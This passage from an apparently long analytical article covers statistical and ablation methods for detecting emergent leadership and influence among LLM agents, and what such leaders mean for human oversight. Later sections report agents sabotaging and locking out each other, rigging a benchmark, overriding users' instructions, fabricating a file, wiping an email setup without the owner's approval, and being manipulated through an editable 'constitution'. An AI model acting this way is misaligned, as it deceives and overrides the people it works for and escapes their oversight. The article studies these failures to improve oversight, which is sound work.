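Both results can be right, because the pooled test (Fisher's method) adds up −2 ln *p* over every group and so uses weak evidence as well as strong. For 600 groups without synergy, the sum should be about 1,200, while a pooled *p*-value of 10⁻¹⁶ requires about 1,650. With 200 shuffles per group, the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/201, which adds 10.6 to the sum, so the 21 passing groups could have added at most 223. Even then, the other 579 would need *p*-values with a geometric mean of about 0.3, compared with about 0.43 by chance. The evidence therefore seems to come from a slight tendency in many groups. This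 calculation assumes that the software counts the real data as one of the shuffles. If it doesn't, it can record a *p*-value of zero, which makes the sum infinite.

The number of passing groups is not very informative. For example, 3.3% of Llama 3.1 8B's groups passed, almost the same share as for GPT-4.1, but Llama's pooled *p*-value was 1.

A significant pooled result means only that the groups, taken together, differ from their shuffled versions. It doesn't identify which groups have synergy, and a small flaw in the shuffling that affected every group could also add up to a significant result.

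The results also depend on the measure. Emergence capacity was significant in 32% of the GPT-4.1 groups overall, but in only 18% of those instructed to think about others. That was the lowest share of any condition, although *I*<sub>3</sub> was highest there. In another check, Riedl used finer categories and a stricter baseline of simulated agents that follow the midpoint strategy without coordinating, and only the groups with the instruction passed.

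Someone monitoring one deployed system cannot pool data from 600 groups. Suppose a test flags 32% of groups that have real coordination and 5% of those that don't, and that 100 out of 1,000 systems have it. The test would flag 32 of those 100 systems and 45 of the other 900, so most alarms would be false, and it would miss 68 systems with real coordination. It makes more sense to run the same design many times before deployment to see whether it tends to produce coordination. Longer records would help in testing a single group, but the game ends when a group succeeds, so the longest records come from the groups that do worst.

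### Finding influence in a log

Synergy is a property of the whole group, but finding a leader requires a measure for each agent. The simplest is degree centrality, the number of links an agent has in a network of replies or mentions. A critical mention counts as much as a friendly one, as in Faulkner and colleagues' network.

PageRank also takes account of who the links come from:

*PR*(*i*) = (1 − *d*)/*N* + *d* Σ<sub>j</sub> *PR*(*j*) *w*<sub>ji</sub>/*W*<sub>j</sub>

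Here *w*<sub>ji</sub> is the number of links from *j* to *i*, *W*<sub>j</sub> is the total number of links from *j*, and *d* is usually 0.85. Each agent passes most of its score to the agents it links to. Suppose Ben and Cleo reply only to Ada, and Ada replies only to Ben. Ada scores 0.49, Ben 0.46 and Cleo 0.05. Ben gets half as many replies as Ada but scores almost as high, because his come from Ada, who has the highest score.

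The direction of the links is easy to get wrong. In Li and colleagues' Moltbook network, a link ran from the agent that replied to the agent it replied to, so agents that got attention scored higher. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) drew links from the influencer to the influenced, and had to reverse them before calculating PageRank. Otherwise, the participants who followed others the most would have had the highest scores. Overall, influence was distributed about the same way among the people and the AI agents in those mixed groups. But when agents made up 50% or 75% of a group, a few of them had scores far above the average.

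Neither measure checks whether anyone's behaviour changed. Transfer entropy comes closer, by asking whether one agent's past helps to predict another's next action:

*T*<sub>Y→X</sub> = *I*(*X*<sub>t+1</sub>; *Y*<sub>t</sub> | *X*<sub>t</sub>)

The bar means "given", so the formula measures only what *Y*'s last action adds to a prediction of *X*'s next action that already uses *X*'s own last action. If *Y* tosses a coin every round and *X* copies the result one round later, the transfer entropy from *Y* to *X* is one bit, and from *X* to *Y* it is zero.

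An agent that always does the same thing has zero transfer entropy to every other agent, because its last action contains no information. In the naming game, a committed agent that repeats one label can convert the whole group, but transfer entropy would never identify it as the source.

Messages are harder to handle than coin tosses, since agents seldom write the same sentence twice. Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, use a language model to work out how predictable each message was:

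*STE*<sub>Y→X</sub> = average of [log₂ *p*(*X* | *X*⁻, *Y*⁻, *Z*⁻) − log₂ *p*(*X* | *X*⁻, *Z*⁻)]

*X* is the message, and *X*⁻, *Y*⁻ and *Z*⁻ are the earlier messages from its writer, from the possible influencer and from everyone else. The model calculates the probability of the message with and without direct access to *Y*⁻. If removing that access halves the probability of each token, the semantic transfer entropy is one bit per token.

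In 300 conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate to charity, the measure averaged 1.70 bits per token from the persuader to the other person and 0.05 in the other direction. A high score doesn't show that the persuader succeeded, because a question like "Will you donate?" makes both "yes" and "no" easier to predict. Personal stories went with lower scores, but Goodall and colleagues say this doesn't necessarily make them less persuasive. In counselling, the score from therapist to client was about twice as high in poor sessions as in good ones.

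The method also leaves other agents' messages unchanged, including those that already repeat what *Y* said. So if a leader works through a deputy, the method may credit the deputy with the leader's influence. *CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar measure to shared memory, tool outputs and program execution as well as messages. It uses "causal influence" to mean this kind of prediction.

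### Common causes and drifting behaviour

One agent's messages can also predict another's because both agents are responding to the same event. Suppose a client shortens a deadline, and the agent in charge of the budget reads the notice one turn before the programmer. Both cut features from their plans, the budget agent first. The budget agent's messages then predict the programmer's, even if the programmer never read them.

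An observer can control for the notice by adding it to the information that the prediction already uses. But if the budget agent wrote the notice, controlling for it would hide a real effect, because the notice would be how that agent influenced the programmer. The right choice depends on who could read and change what, which the log may not record.

Gradual change is a less obvious problem. Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026) measured its effect in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained simple reinforcement learners for 12,000 rounds in two games, a social dilemma and a coordination race, then paired agents from separate runs. These agents had never interacted, so any influence detected between them was a false alarm. The usual test compares their transfer entropy with the values after shuffling one agent's actions, and should give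 a false alarm about 5% of the time. It flagged all 2,000 pairs from the social dilemma and 99.95% of those from the coordination race.

The cause was the training schedule. The learners start by acting at random and explore less and less until about round 7,800. In the social dilemma, an agent cooperates about half the time at first and almost never by the end. If one agent cooperates, it is therefore probably early in the run, when the other is also more likely to cooperate. Shuffling spreads the first agent's early actions over the whole run, which removes this link, so the real data always look more predictable than the shuffled data.

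Sliding one record along in time instead of shuffling it did not help, with false alarms in 100% and 98.2% of pairs. Nor does it help if the agents change at different speeds. Papadopoulos and Psannis got far better results by discarding the first 8,000 rounds, or by shuffling only within short blocks of training time so that early actions stay early. A third method told the prediction how far training had progressed. These were the rates of false alarms:

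| Method | Social dilemma, one learner per run | Social dilemma, four learners per run | Coordination race, four learners per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard early rounds | 3.05% | 8.20% | 11.80% |
| Shuffle within blocks | 5.25% | 9.80% | 5.50% |
| Control for training time | 5.05% | 20.25% | 8.55% |

No method worked in every case. Shuffling within blocks was good at finding quick reactions. When the researchers added artificial links of a certain strength to the social dilemma data, it found 82.5% of them, while controlling for training time found 58.0%. But shuffling within blocks can miss an influence that builds up slowly. In another test, where the real influence came from an agent whose behaviour changed gradually, it found 43% of the links, while discarding early rounds found 58%.

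Prompted language models don't follow such a schedule, but Papadopoulos and Psannis got the same false alarms from made-up series with no agents. Two agents on a software project may both talk less about design and more about testing as the weeks pass, which could be enough to cause a false alarm. The problem may also affect Riedl's tests, since a group's guesses change as it closes in on the target. Riedl removed steady trends and, in some checks, the pattern that the midpoint strategy would produce, but a little remaining drift in every group could still add up in a pooled test.

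### Changing one agent and running the group again

The surest way to find out whether an agent matters is to change it and leave everything else the same. The simplest version removes each agent in turn:

effect of *i* = *v*(all agents) − *v*(all agents except *i*)

Here *v* is the average result over many runs. This leave-one-out test fails when two agents can do the same job. Removing either one changes nothing, so both score zero, even though the group would fail if both were removed. The Shapley value avoids this by averaging an agent's contribution over every possible smaller team, and would give each of the two half the credit. It needs results for every combination of agents, or 32 teams for five agents and 1,024 for ten.

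In *Agents that Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on teams of four to six GPT-5.4 agents doing tasks such as planning, office work and programming. The rankings mostly agreed, with average correlations of 0.66 to 0.82 depending on the kind of change. Agreement was much lower (0.10 to 0.50) on the office tasks, where two agents had the same role. Leave-one-out used one-twelfth to one-half as many tokens as the other method.

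An agent's measured importance depended on whether it was removed or had its model replaced. In teams with a central orchestrator, removal concentrated importance in a few agents, above all the orchestrator, because the system can't run properly without it. Importance was spread much more evenly when Lu and colleagues kept every role but replaced one agent's model with GPT-OSS-120B. A removal test can therefore make an agent look like a leader just because the system needs it to function. Replacing the agent's model shows whether its particular decisions matter, though the result also depends on the substitute.

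An experimenter can also silence an agent by keeping it in the list of participants but withholding its messages. Unlike removal, this may lead the others to wait for it or start doing its work. El Kandoussi's groups reacted to their failed member about 0.6 times per run when agents had neutral labels and 2.4 times when they had real model names. Shuffling the order of the agents raised the rate to 3.5, so names were not the only factor. In each case, the group was responding to the absence itself as well as to the missing messages. Renaming agents tests the effect of a title, but a name can change more than status, since real model names made all of El Kandoussi's agents write more about technology.

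Experimenters should choose which outcome to measure as carefully as they choose what to change. Lu and colleagues tested a team of medical agents for both diagnostic accuracy and ethical reasoning, and the roles ranked in almost opposite order on the two measures. Replacing the model behind the "Specialist" slightly lowered accuracy but raised the ethics score more than any other replacement. The quality of the result may be the wrong outcome to measure when looking for a leader. An agent that always decides which of two equally good databases the group uses has great influence, but removing it would leave the quality unchanged. In that case, the experimenter should record which database the group chose.

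Chance can easily make a member look like a leader here too. Suppose a group picks one database in 14 of 20 runs with a certain agent and in 6 of 20 without it. A gap that large would arise by luck about 2.6% of the time. But if the experimenter tests all seven members, there is roughly a one in six chance that at least one will show such a gap by luck. More runs would help, as would retesting the suspected leader in a fresh set of runs.

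Lu and colleagues found that language models are an unreliable substitute for reruns, which take a lot of compute. When asked to read the logs of planning tasks and judge what would have happened without an agent, the models were wrong in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because they predicted success for teams that failed. GPT-5.4 was no better than GPT-5-mini. A real test that takes less compute is to change one agent's prompt at a time and measure the effect on the final result, as *IF-MAP* (2026) does to find the agent most worth improving. That agent may not be the leader or the one responsible for past failures.

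### Matching measures to questions

| Question | Measure | Data needed | Main false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do agents behave differently? | Cosine similarity or Jensen-Shannon divergence | Categorised actions for each agent | Too few actions per agent |
| Do the differences last? | Models with and without agent-specific terms | Each agent's behaviour over many rounds | An early accident that an agent keeps repeating |
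| Do the roles fit together? | Synergy, compared with identity and timing shuffles | Many rounds, and preferably many groups | A trend that all the agents share |
| Who gets attention? | Degree centrality or PageRank | Replies or mentions, with their direction | Criticism that counts as support |
| Whose behaviour predicts what others do? | Transfer entropy | A long record of actions, or messages and a model that gives their probabilities | A common cause, or behaviour that drifts |
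| Who changes the outcome? | Removing, replacing or silencing an agent | Many reruns from the same starting point | An agent that the system merely needs in order to run |
| Does a name or title matter? | Swapping names while keeping messages the same | Saved messages and many reruns | A name that changes behaviour for reasons other than status |

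## When an apparent hierarchy is a product of the experiment

Even a stable, statistically significant role or ranking may come from how researchers set up the study. They can produce it by asking for it in the prompt, using an experiment the model recognises, writing it into the simulator's code, or choosing a task in which the behaviour has no downside for the agent.

### Four ways to build in a hierarchy

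Some prompts explicitly set up a hierarchy, as Barkett's did by stating whose judgement should take precedence. Others encourage one less obviously. *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* required agents in a simulated society to rate each other's actions on five scales, including how much respect an action conveyed and whether it was an attempt to command, negotiate or submit. These agents might have ranked one another anyway, but their instructions made them think about rank in every round.

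Changing a prompt during a run causes a similar problem. *OpenLife* (2026) describes six agents on the chat platform Discord that developed different social roles. The agents' spontaneous activity rose steeply after the researchers rewrote the system prompt, and the researchers concede that they can't cleanly separate emergent behavior from the effects of the new instructions.

A model may also imitate human behaviour described in its training data. Barkett's trials follow the same steps as Berger and colleagues' published experiment. A model that recognises those steps could defer in the junior role because that is the known result, even if the prompt never mentions the theory.

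The simulator's code can also produce the pattern. *Emergent Relational Order* reports that a stable division of labour formed without central coordination. But after each round, the program added the share of time an agent had spent on each resource to its skill at producing that resource:

*s*<sub>t+1</sub>(*r*) = *s*<sub>t</sub>(*r*) + *ℓ*<sub>t</sub>(*r*)

Here *s* is the agent's skill at producing resource *r*, and *ℓ* is the share of its time it spends on that resource. Suppose an agent starts with a skill of 2 in all three resources and spends all its time on the first. After 30 rounds its skills are 32, 2 and 2. The match between its labour and its skills, one of the paper's scores for division of labour, rises from 0.58 to almost 1. Any other fixed split of time would also bring the score close to 1 if the agent kept to it, because each round brings the proportions of its skills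 closer to the proportions of its time.

Agents in that society could also propose how others should work without losing anything, and Barkett's agents likewise lost nothing by deferring. If agents faced a penalty for each proposal, or earned points for accuracy, some of them might no longer appear to be leaders or followers.

### The PIMMUR audit

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) examines how common such problems are in simulations of social behaviour. The audit team checked 576 studies, from 350 papers published between December 2022 and May 2026, against six principles whose initials form the name. These are the shares of studies that met each one, according to the September 2026 version:

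| Principle | Requirement | All studies | Collaboration and division of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents have distinct backgrounds, traits or roles | 85.4% | 90.9% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to each other, not to a summary that the researcher wrote | 92.6% | 95.5% |
| Memory | Agents carry information from one round to the next | 83.5% | 94.4% |
| Minimal control | The prompt does not steer agents towards the expected result | 46.7% | 27.8% |
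| Unawareness | Fewer than three of six test models can identify the experiment's aim | 37.7% | 61.1% |
| Realism | Researchers compare the results with data on people | 36.1% | 14.3% |

91.1% of the studies broke at least one principle, and only 14 clearly met all six. The percentages in the table exclude studies that reported too little to judge. The audit found 22 studies of collaboration and division of labour, and the 27.8% for minimal control is probably five of 18 studies.

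The team gave six recent models each study's instructions and asked them to infer the experiment and its expected outcome. The models identified the aim in 65.2% of cases overall and in 47.2% of cases for collaboration and division of labour, but prompts in this area steered the agents more often than average. In an earlier pilot, older models identified the aim in 50.8% of cases. The paper attributes the rise to more capable models, although the pilot covered only 39 papers, so the mix of experiments also changed.

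The figures for steering are rougher, because they depend on the judgement of the same six models. For collaboration and division of labour, GPT-5.6-Terra approved 5.6% of the prompts and Gemini 3.7 Flash approved 50%. On 33 simulations, the models' agreement with human verdicts averaged 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models tended to flag personality descriptions that human experts considered acceptable.

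The audit concerns claims about human society, and the paper states that its principles do not apply to studies concerned only with what a group of machines does. A developer who wants to know whether coding agents will form a hierarchy does not need to compare them with people, so the 91.1% figure overstates the problem for that kind of work. Minimal control and unawareness still matter because they help show whether the researcher imposed the behaviour. The profile principle can even be misleading in research on emergent roles, since a study can meet it by assigning each agent a role.

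The team also reran five published experiments. In one, the original prompt included an instruction to show confirmation bias when reading fake news. Without that instruction, the share of agents that believed the news fell from 56% to 33%. A second experiment tested the theory that friendships and enmities among three people settle into balanced patterns, such as two friends with a common enemy. When agents had to infer relationships from conversation instead of reading them as labels, the share of balanced trios fell from 61% to 34%. Agents that saw the labels often mentioned the theory in their reasoning. In a third experiment, messages passed along a chain lost their meaning faster once the team removed an instruction to be accurate.

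In the fourth experiment, agents deferred to a majority less when they had to work out its opinion from a discussion than when they read a tally of votes. The paper attributes the difference to the original design, but a discussion also makes the majority harder to see and introduces arguments, so the weaker effect doesn't prove that the original effect was false.

The fifth result, the one most closely related to status, held up. In the original experiment, newcomers to a network saw how many friends each agent had, and a few agents ended up with far more friends than the rest. When the team hid those numbers and had agents get to know each other by talking, the network was still about as unequal.

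According to the abstract, reported effects "often vanish or reverse", but some only shrank. For example, a third of the agents still believed the fake news. The team chose experiments that broke the minimal control or unawareness requirements and had complete code available, so the five results can't show what share of the 576 studies would fail.

### Recall in the naming game

Recognition is also central to a dispute about Flint Ashery and colleagues' finding that groups of language models settle on a shared name. Barrie and Törnberg (2025) raised two objections in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*.

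One objection is that the code itself promotes agreement. When two agents choose the same name, the program makes them drop all the others, which makes further matches more likely whatever the language model contributes. Flint Ashery and colleagues reply that this is a standard rule of the game and applies only within a pair. Different pairs may settle on different names, so a pair that keeps its own can delay agreement across the group. This is a fair answer to the charge that group-wide agreement is trivial. But simple programs with the same rule also reach agreement, so we can learn little about language models from agreement alone.

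The other objection is that the models may be reproducing research they have read. Barrie and Törnberg showed 14 models the game's instructions, then asked what theory it resembled, what to do after a match and how the game would end. Most models recognised a coordination game and recommended repeating the successful choice. Fewer, but still many, predicted the final outcome. The behaviour would look the same from outside whether the agents were organising themselves or acting out what they knew about such games.

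When Flint Ashery and colleagues asked a further question, every model they tested answered as if it were playing against a single opponent. An agent that followed its own advice would stick to the first name that worked, which could leave a group divided between several names. The agents evidently didn't do this, since their groups agreed on a name and could later switch to another. In their reply, the researchers add that recognising a game doesn't prove that a model uses what it knows about it, though they admit that this is difficult to test conclusively.

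Part of the disagreement is over the word "emergent". Flint Ashery and colleagues apply it to any group-wide pattern that arises from local choices without a central authority. A pattern can fit that definition even if every agent learned its habits from training text. For example, agents might learn from training to repeat what worked, while chance encounters decide which name the group adopts. The strongest evidence that interaction contributes is Flint Ashery and colleagues' finding that groups can develop preferences their members lack individually. That finding does not settle Barrie and Törnberg's question of whether models organise themselves as people do.

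One suggestion is to test models on an entirely new game, since disguising a familiar one with odd symbols probably wouldn't work. Researchers could also look inside a model for signs that it is using knowledge of the game. *The PIMMUR Principles* proposes using models trained only on historical texts, such as Talkie-13B, which should have no knowledge of experiments devised after about 1950. If a group of these models agreed on a name, the agreement could not come from memorized research on the naming game.

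This test would be less decisive for hierarchies, because old books are full of masters, servants and officers. The books would not describe Berger and colleagues' experiments, but a model trained on them could still have learned from novels that juniors defer to their superiors.

### Group favouritism with better controls

Another way to test for recall is to create a situation in which the textbook prediction is wrong. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Yujiao Chen, October 2026) does this for the well-known finding that people favour their own group even when the groups are arbitrary. Chen split eight agents into two groups with names such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Each agent then made separate decisions under conditions that differed in one respect at a time. Chen measured favouritism as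 the points an agent gave to its own group minus the points it gave to the other.

Earlier studies of this kind made agents give all the points away. Under that rule, showing group labels to GPT-4.1-mini agents with no shared history raised their favouritism by 6.2 points. When the agents could keep points for themselves, the labels raised it by only 1.8 points. Across the 12 models with a large label effect, the median effect fell from about 6 points to about 2. Shared history mattered more when agents could keep points, and its effect on GPT-4.1-mini rose from 0.4 points to 3.8.

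Some of this change may reflect how many points the agents gave away. Suppose an agent always gives three-quarters of what it hands out to its own group. Its favouritism is 3 − 1 = 2 if it hands out four points, but rises to 7.5 − 2.5 = 5 if it hands out all ten, although it is no more biased. Most models kept between 3.4 and 8.7 points when they had no history and far fewer when they had one, so the raw scores probably exaggerate the effect of history.

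Scripted histories provide stronger evidence, because they can change the direction of the favouritism as well as its size. Yujiao Chen replaced the agents' real records with invented ones. When the record showed everyone sharing equally, favouritism was between 0 and 1.6 points in all 15 OpenAI models. When it showed the agent's own group favouring the other group, every model also favoured the other group, by 0.8 to 9 points. The agents mostly copied the behaviour they had seen, whereas agents reciting the textbook result would have favoured their own group.

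Another control tested whether agents held a lasting bias towards their group. Agents with a history still favoured members of their group after the group labels disappeared, which earlier work had interpreted as evidence of this bias. But when Chen also gave the members new names, the favouritism fell to about zero on 14 of the 15 models, because the agents had been recognising individuals.

Watching only what a group does by itself can be misleading, as GPT-6 Astra shows. Its agents split the points equally in 590 of 592 replies after live rounds, so they never saw any favouritism to copy. When given a scripted history in which each group favoured itself, they favoured their own group by 5.6 points.

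The explanation doesn't fit every model equally well. Claude Opus 5.5 copied generosity towards the other group but mostly did not copy favouritism towards its own. Rewriting the task in plain prose removed the effect of history on GPT-4.1-mini, and only nine models showed the effect under every rewording.

These scripted histories would not meet the interaction principle, because the other agents' behaviour is fixed in advance. That is a weakness in a simulation of society, but here it lets experimenters isolate the cause. They could test rank in the same way by giving agents a log in which juniors regularly overrule a senior. If the agents then stop deferring to the senior, they are probably copying the behaviour in the log rather than simply obeying the title.

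### Switching parts of the system off

In a complex simulator, several components could produce the same hierarchy. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) argues that the appearance of a pattern can't identify the rule behind it, and recommends changing the suspected cause and measuring the effect. When the suspect is a module in the software, a careful test has four steps:

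1. Trace whether the module's output reaches the agents' prompts or actions.
2. Run the simulation with the module on and then off, keeping the random seeds and all other settings the same.
3. Check that conditions which don't use the module stay the same.
4. Repeat the comparison with agents that can't communicate, to see whether the effect requires interaction.

*The Contagion Tensor* (Liu, 2026) used such a comparison to examine how agents' outputs changed as they exchanged text or images. It measured how far their choices departed from an even spread over ten categories, relative to isolated agents working with text. The score averaged 1.40 for images and 0.84 for text, which suggested that the two spread differently through a group. Liu then switched off a module that added random noise and a shift to the image agents' output. The image score fell to 0.87, and the text score did not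 change. With the module on, even isolated agents scored about 1.5, so the high image score did not depend on communication.

An effect that is an artefact in one simulator may still occur elsewhere. When Liu gave real images to GPT-4o-mini agents, the score was 1.72, compared with 1.02 for text. To attribute that difference to interaction, a researcher would again need to compare these agents with isolated ones that see the images.

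Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Computation or Merely Naming?*, inspected an agent system with 25 modules that had names such as "theory of mind" and "global workspace". In 18 of them, the computed value never reached the system's output. Removing one of these could not change the agents' behaviour, so a researcher who removed it without first tracing its output might wrongly conclude that the behaviour had emerged without the module.

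*Emergent Relational Order* also reports a removal test. Removing the modules for emotion, moral judgement and social identity reduced average authority by 70% with DeepSeek-V3 and by 39% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but the division-of-labour score barely changed. The paper concludes that the language models specialise largely by themselves, while authority depends on the modules. But the rule that turns past labour into skill was still running, and it could have kept the division-of-labour score high. The researchers would have to switch it off to find out. The fall in authority is more informative, although it points to the designers' modules as a cause. It may also reflect fewer proposals to other agents, since agents that make none score zero for authority.

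Experimenters can't always remove a suspected cause of a hierarchy, because every agent needs some prompt and usually some memory, but they can swap these between agents. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) ran the same simulated world of 50 agents ten times. The agents had fixed personas but no task, and chose whom to contact. Some pairs formed lasting ties in several runs, more often than chance or the agents' general sociability would explain. Giving an agent another's persona or memories moved its measured behaviour about 60% of the way towards the other agent's.

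The ties recurred across runs, so they were not accidents of one run. But they may still have depended on the design, since every run began with the same personas. With other models or sets of personas, pairs did not recur more often than sociability would explain. A hierarchy that returns in every rerun could likewise come from the agents that the designer chose.

### Whether the origin matters

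Suppose a team of coding agents keeps accepting faulty designs from an agent called "senior architect". It may not matter to the person responsible whether the other agents learned this deference from office novels, psychology papers or one another, because the software breaks in each case. That person can measure how often the team accepts faulty designs and test a remedy without settling the dispute over emergence. Even recalled behaviour matters, because it has real consequences once agents can edit files or spend money.

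Investigating the origin of the behaviour helps to predict where it will appear and what will stop it. If the agents defer because they recognise a famous experiment, they may not defer in ordinary work. Agents could also behave well only because they recognise a test. If the habit comes from training, every copy of the model probably has it, so replacing one copy with another won't help. If it comes from the team's history, clearing the log might be enough to stop it.

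For these decisions, knowing what triggers the behaviour is usually more useful than knowing how the model acquired it. Someone who had seen only GPT-6 Astra's equal splits might add a biased team's log to its memory without expecting trouble. If they knew that the model copies the conduct in its log, they could foresee the problem without knowing where in training the habit began.

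## What unappointed leaders mean for human oversight

Anyone who runs a team of agents has specified who may instruct whom, even if only in a configuration file. For example, a coordinator hands out tasks, a tester can reject code, and a named employee approves the release. But these roles don't show whose ideas the team adopts. If the other agents always build on the tester's suggestions for the database, the tester is in effect designing it, and an employee who reads only the coordinator's messages could miss this.

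Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that some AI systems in large networks could become more central than anyone intended. They also say AI systems may come to deal with each other more than with people, because other AI systems respond faster or cost less.

### Shared errors and false agreement

An influential agent's mistakes spread further than other agents' do. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report commissioned by the Australian government, cites an experiment by Barrak on a team with a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed initial plan was the best single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors that reached them.

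An agent can have this effect without being assigned the role of planner. In the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a chat and files, four agents were organising an event when one of them, o3, invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name instead of reporting that there was no list, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. Each agent spent more than eight hours over four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

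Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes a similar search in the Village, in which the agents treated the human correction as gaslighting. They had logs of their search, but these showed only that they had looked for the document. Correcting the agent that made a mistake may therefore not be enough. By then the mistake is in files and memories that the other agents trust, and someone has to find every copy.

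Agreement among agents also loses its value as a check when they follow a leader. Suppose a company has three agents review each contract, and a person reads only the contracts the agents disagree on. If two of the agents simply follow the third, each contract gets only one independent review.

*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes a live test in which 20 researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 trying to break a set of agents. The agents had email accounts, lasting memory, access to the chat platform Discord and broad control of their own virtual machines. One researcher emailed two of them, Doug and Mira, pretending to be their owner and warning that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. Both agents rightly rejected the email, but they checked the story by asking the Discord account whether it was genuine, and an impostor would also have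 said yes. One agent then called their matching verdicts "good redundancy", though the second verdict added almost nothing because both agents had trusted the same account.

### Who answers for the outcome

When something goes wrong, the cause can be hard to find because the record may be incomplete, and even in a complete record the decisive step may be hard to spot. Reid and colleagues add that sometimes there is no decisive step, because the harm came from a combination of actions that were each reasonable. An unappointed leader makes the search harder, since the decisive step may be a casual suggestion from an agent with no formal authority.

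Doug and Mira also show how one agent can change another's rules. A researcher asked each of them to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When the two later discussed this, Doug argued that the request was an attempt at manipulation, and Mira said it would refuse such requests in future. The new policy was sensible, but Doug had no authority over Mira. Mira asked their owner for guidance in the chat, but the agents settled the matter between themselves. Shapira and colleagues found no record of the policy in Mira's memory files, so it's unclear whether Mira would have kept to it. If Mira had, someone who inspected only its files would not have found out why.

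The instructions an apparent leader spreads can also come from a person outside the group. A researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to adopt a "constitution" for its Discord server, in an online document that the researcher could still edit. By adding to the document, the researcher got Ash to remove people from the server and to try to talk other agents into shutting down. Ash refused about half the time at first, but always gave in after the researcher reworded the instructions. It also sent the document to other agents unprompted. Those agents might have seen Ash as a leader, although the researcher was writing the rules.

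In another case, a researcher asked Ash to keep a secret and then to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it wiped its entire local email setup, with the researcher's approval but without its owner's. Shapira and colleagues leave open whether the fault lay with the researcher, the agent, the owner who had set no access controls, the developers of the agent software, or the company that trained the model.

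The law doesn't yet settle who is liable either. As Hammond and colleagues explain, liability often depends on whether someone failed to take reasonable care, and courts have said little about what users and developers should expect of agents. Even if a person answers for each agent, a court may have to divide the blame among several of those people.

An organisation can settle part of this in advance by giving responsibility to a role, such as the system's owner or the person who approves its actions. Reid and colleagues recommend this because somebody is then accountable even if nobody can tell which agent caused the harm. The Australian Government's *Whole of AI lifecycle*, part of a technical standard for its agencies, requires them to assign human accountability for decisions that result from agentic systems. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence*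 advises departments to consider such systems only when accountability is "clearly defined and designated".

Naming a responsible person also helps because the name stays the same when the agents change, even if influence among them shifts. Suppose the company moves its tester from a small model to a large one without changing the chart. In the naming game, larger models' labels usually prevailed, so the new tester may start setting conventions where the old one followed them. This is an inference from a simple game, and real projects may differ. Hammond and colleagues suggest introducing model updates gradually. The company could also rerun a few saved projects with the old and new models and compare which agents' proposals survive.

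### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Anthropic tested what happens when agents have instructions that are each valid but can't all be carried out. Three copies of the same Claude model had to convert the same Python program, each into a different programming language. At first, none of them knew about the others. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model, each lasting up to four hours.

All the models soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged each other's work, protected their own, and sometimes disguised what they were doing. Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended:

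- **Force.** One agent shut the others out.
- **Passivity.** All but one agent gave up.
- **Truce.** All the agents agreed on a way to end the conflict.
- **No settlement.** The conflict was still going on when time ran out.

Most episodes with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce. In many of the truces, the agents apologised, cleaned up the harmful code and asked for a human to step in.

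The 98% describes only how the episodes ended. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force, then reversed what it had done and agreed to a truce. Someone who checked only the final state would have missed that one agent had locked out the others. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better coordinated, and may take forceful action sooner.

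In several episodes, the Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language produced the fastest program. The agent assigned Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust, and warned itself in its reasoning not to be seen "metric shopping". The agents assigned Go and TypeScript lost, handed over the codebase and abandoned their users' instructions.

This was a far better way to coordinate than sabotage. At most one of the three instructions could succeed, and the agents found a rule they all accepted and followed. Three engineers in the same position might have done much the same.

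The engineers, however, would probably have had some authority to choose the language. These agents had been told which one to use, perhaps for reasons other than performance. A user might want TypeScript because the staff who will maintain the program know it, and a speed test doesn't measure that. The agent that gained most from the contest had also influenced the choice of tests. Two users therefore had their choice of language overturned by a contest they had never agreed to.

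Because the agents could not satisfy everyone, they had reason to ask the users which instruction should give way. They could have run the same tests, left the Python version in place and sent everyone the results. This would have kept the useful part of the contest and left the choice with people. Letting the result stand would be easier to justify if the users had agreed beforehand to settle conflicts by performance, or if nobody could reach them and delay would do harm. Without such an agreement, the agents coordinated well, but the people they worked for lost authority.

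Anthropic's truce category requires only that all the agents agree, so the 98% presumably includes both episodes in which they called for a human and episodes in which they dropped their instructions. For oversight, it would be more useful to know how often every user either got the requested result or had a chance to decide.

### Monitoring the group and auditing its work

These problems would be hard to find by testing one agent at a time. Hammond and colleagues recommend monitoring whole networks as well as the systems in them, including how often AI systems interact with each other and with people, whether they form clusters, and how central they become. As of 2026, the Australian Government's *Monitor*, from the same standard, requires agencies to monitor both individual agents and the entire system. It suggests following the sequence of actions, the interactions between agents and any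 conflicts. It also recommends a "control tower", a central place where staff can see which agents are running and trace errors.

The guidance doesn't mention finding out whose contributions decide the result, so an agency could follow all of it without noticing that its tester makes the design decisions. Agents may also act faster than staff can review them.

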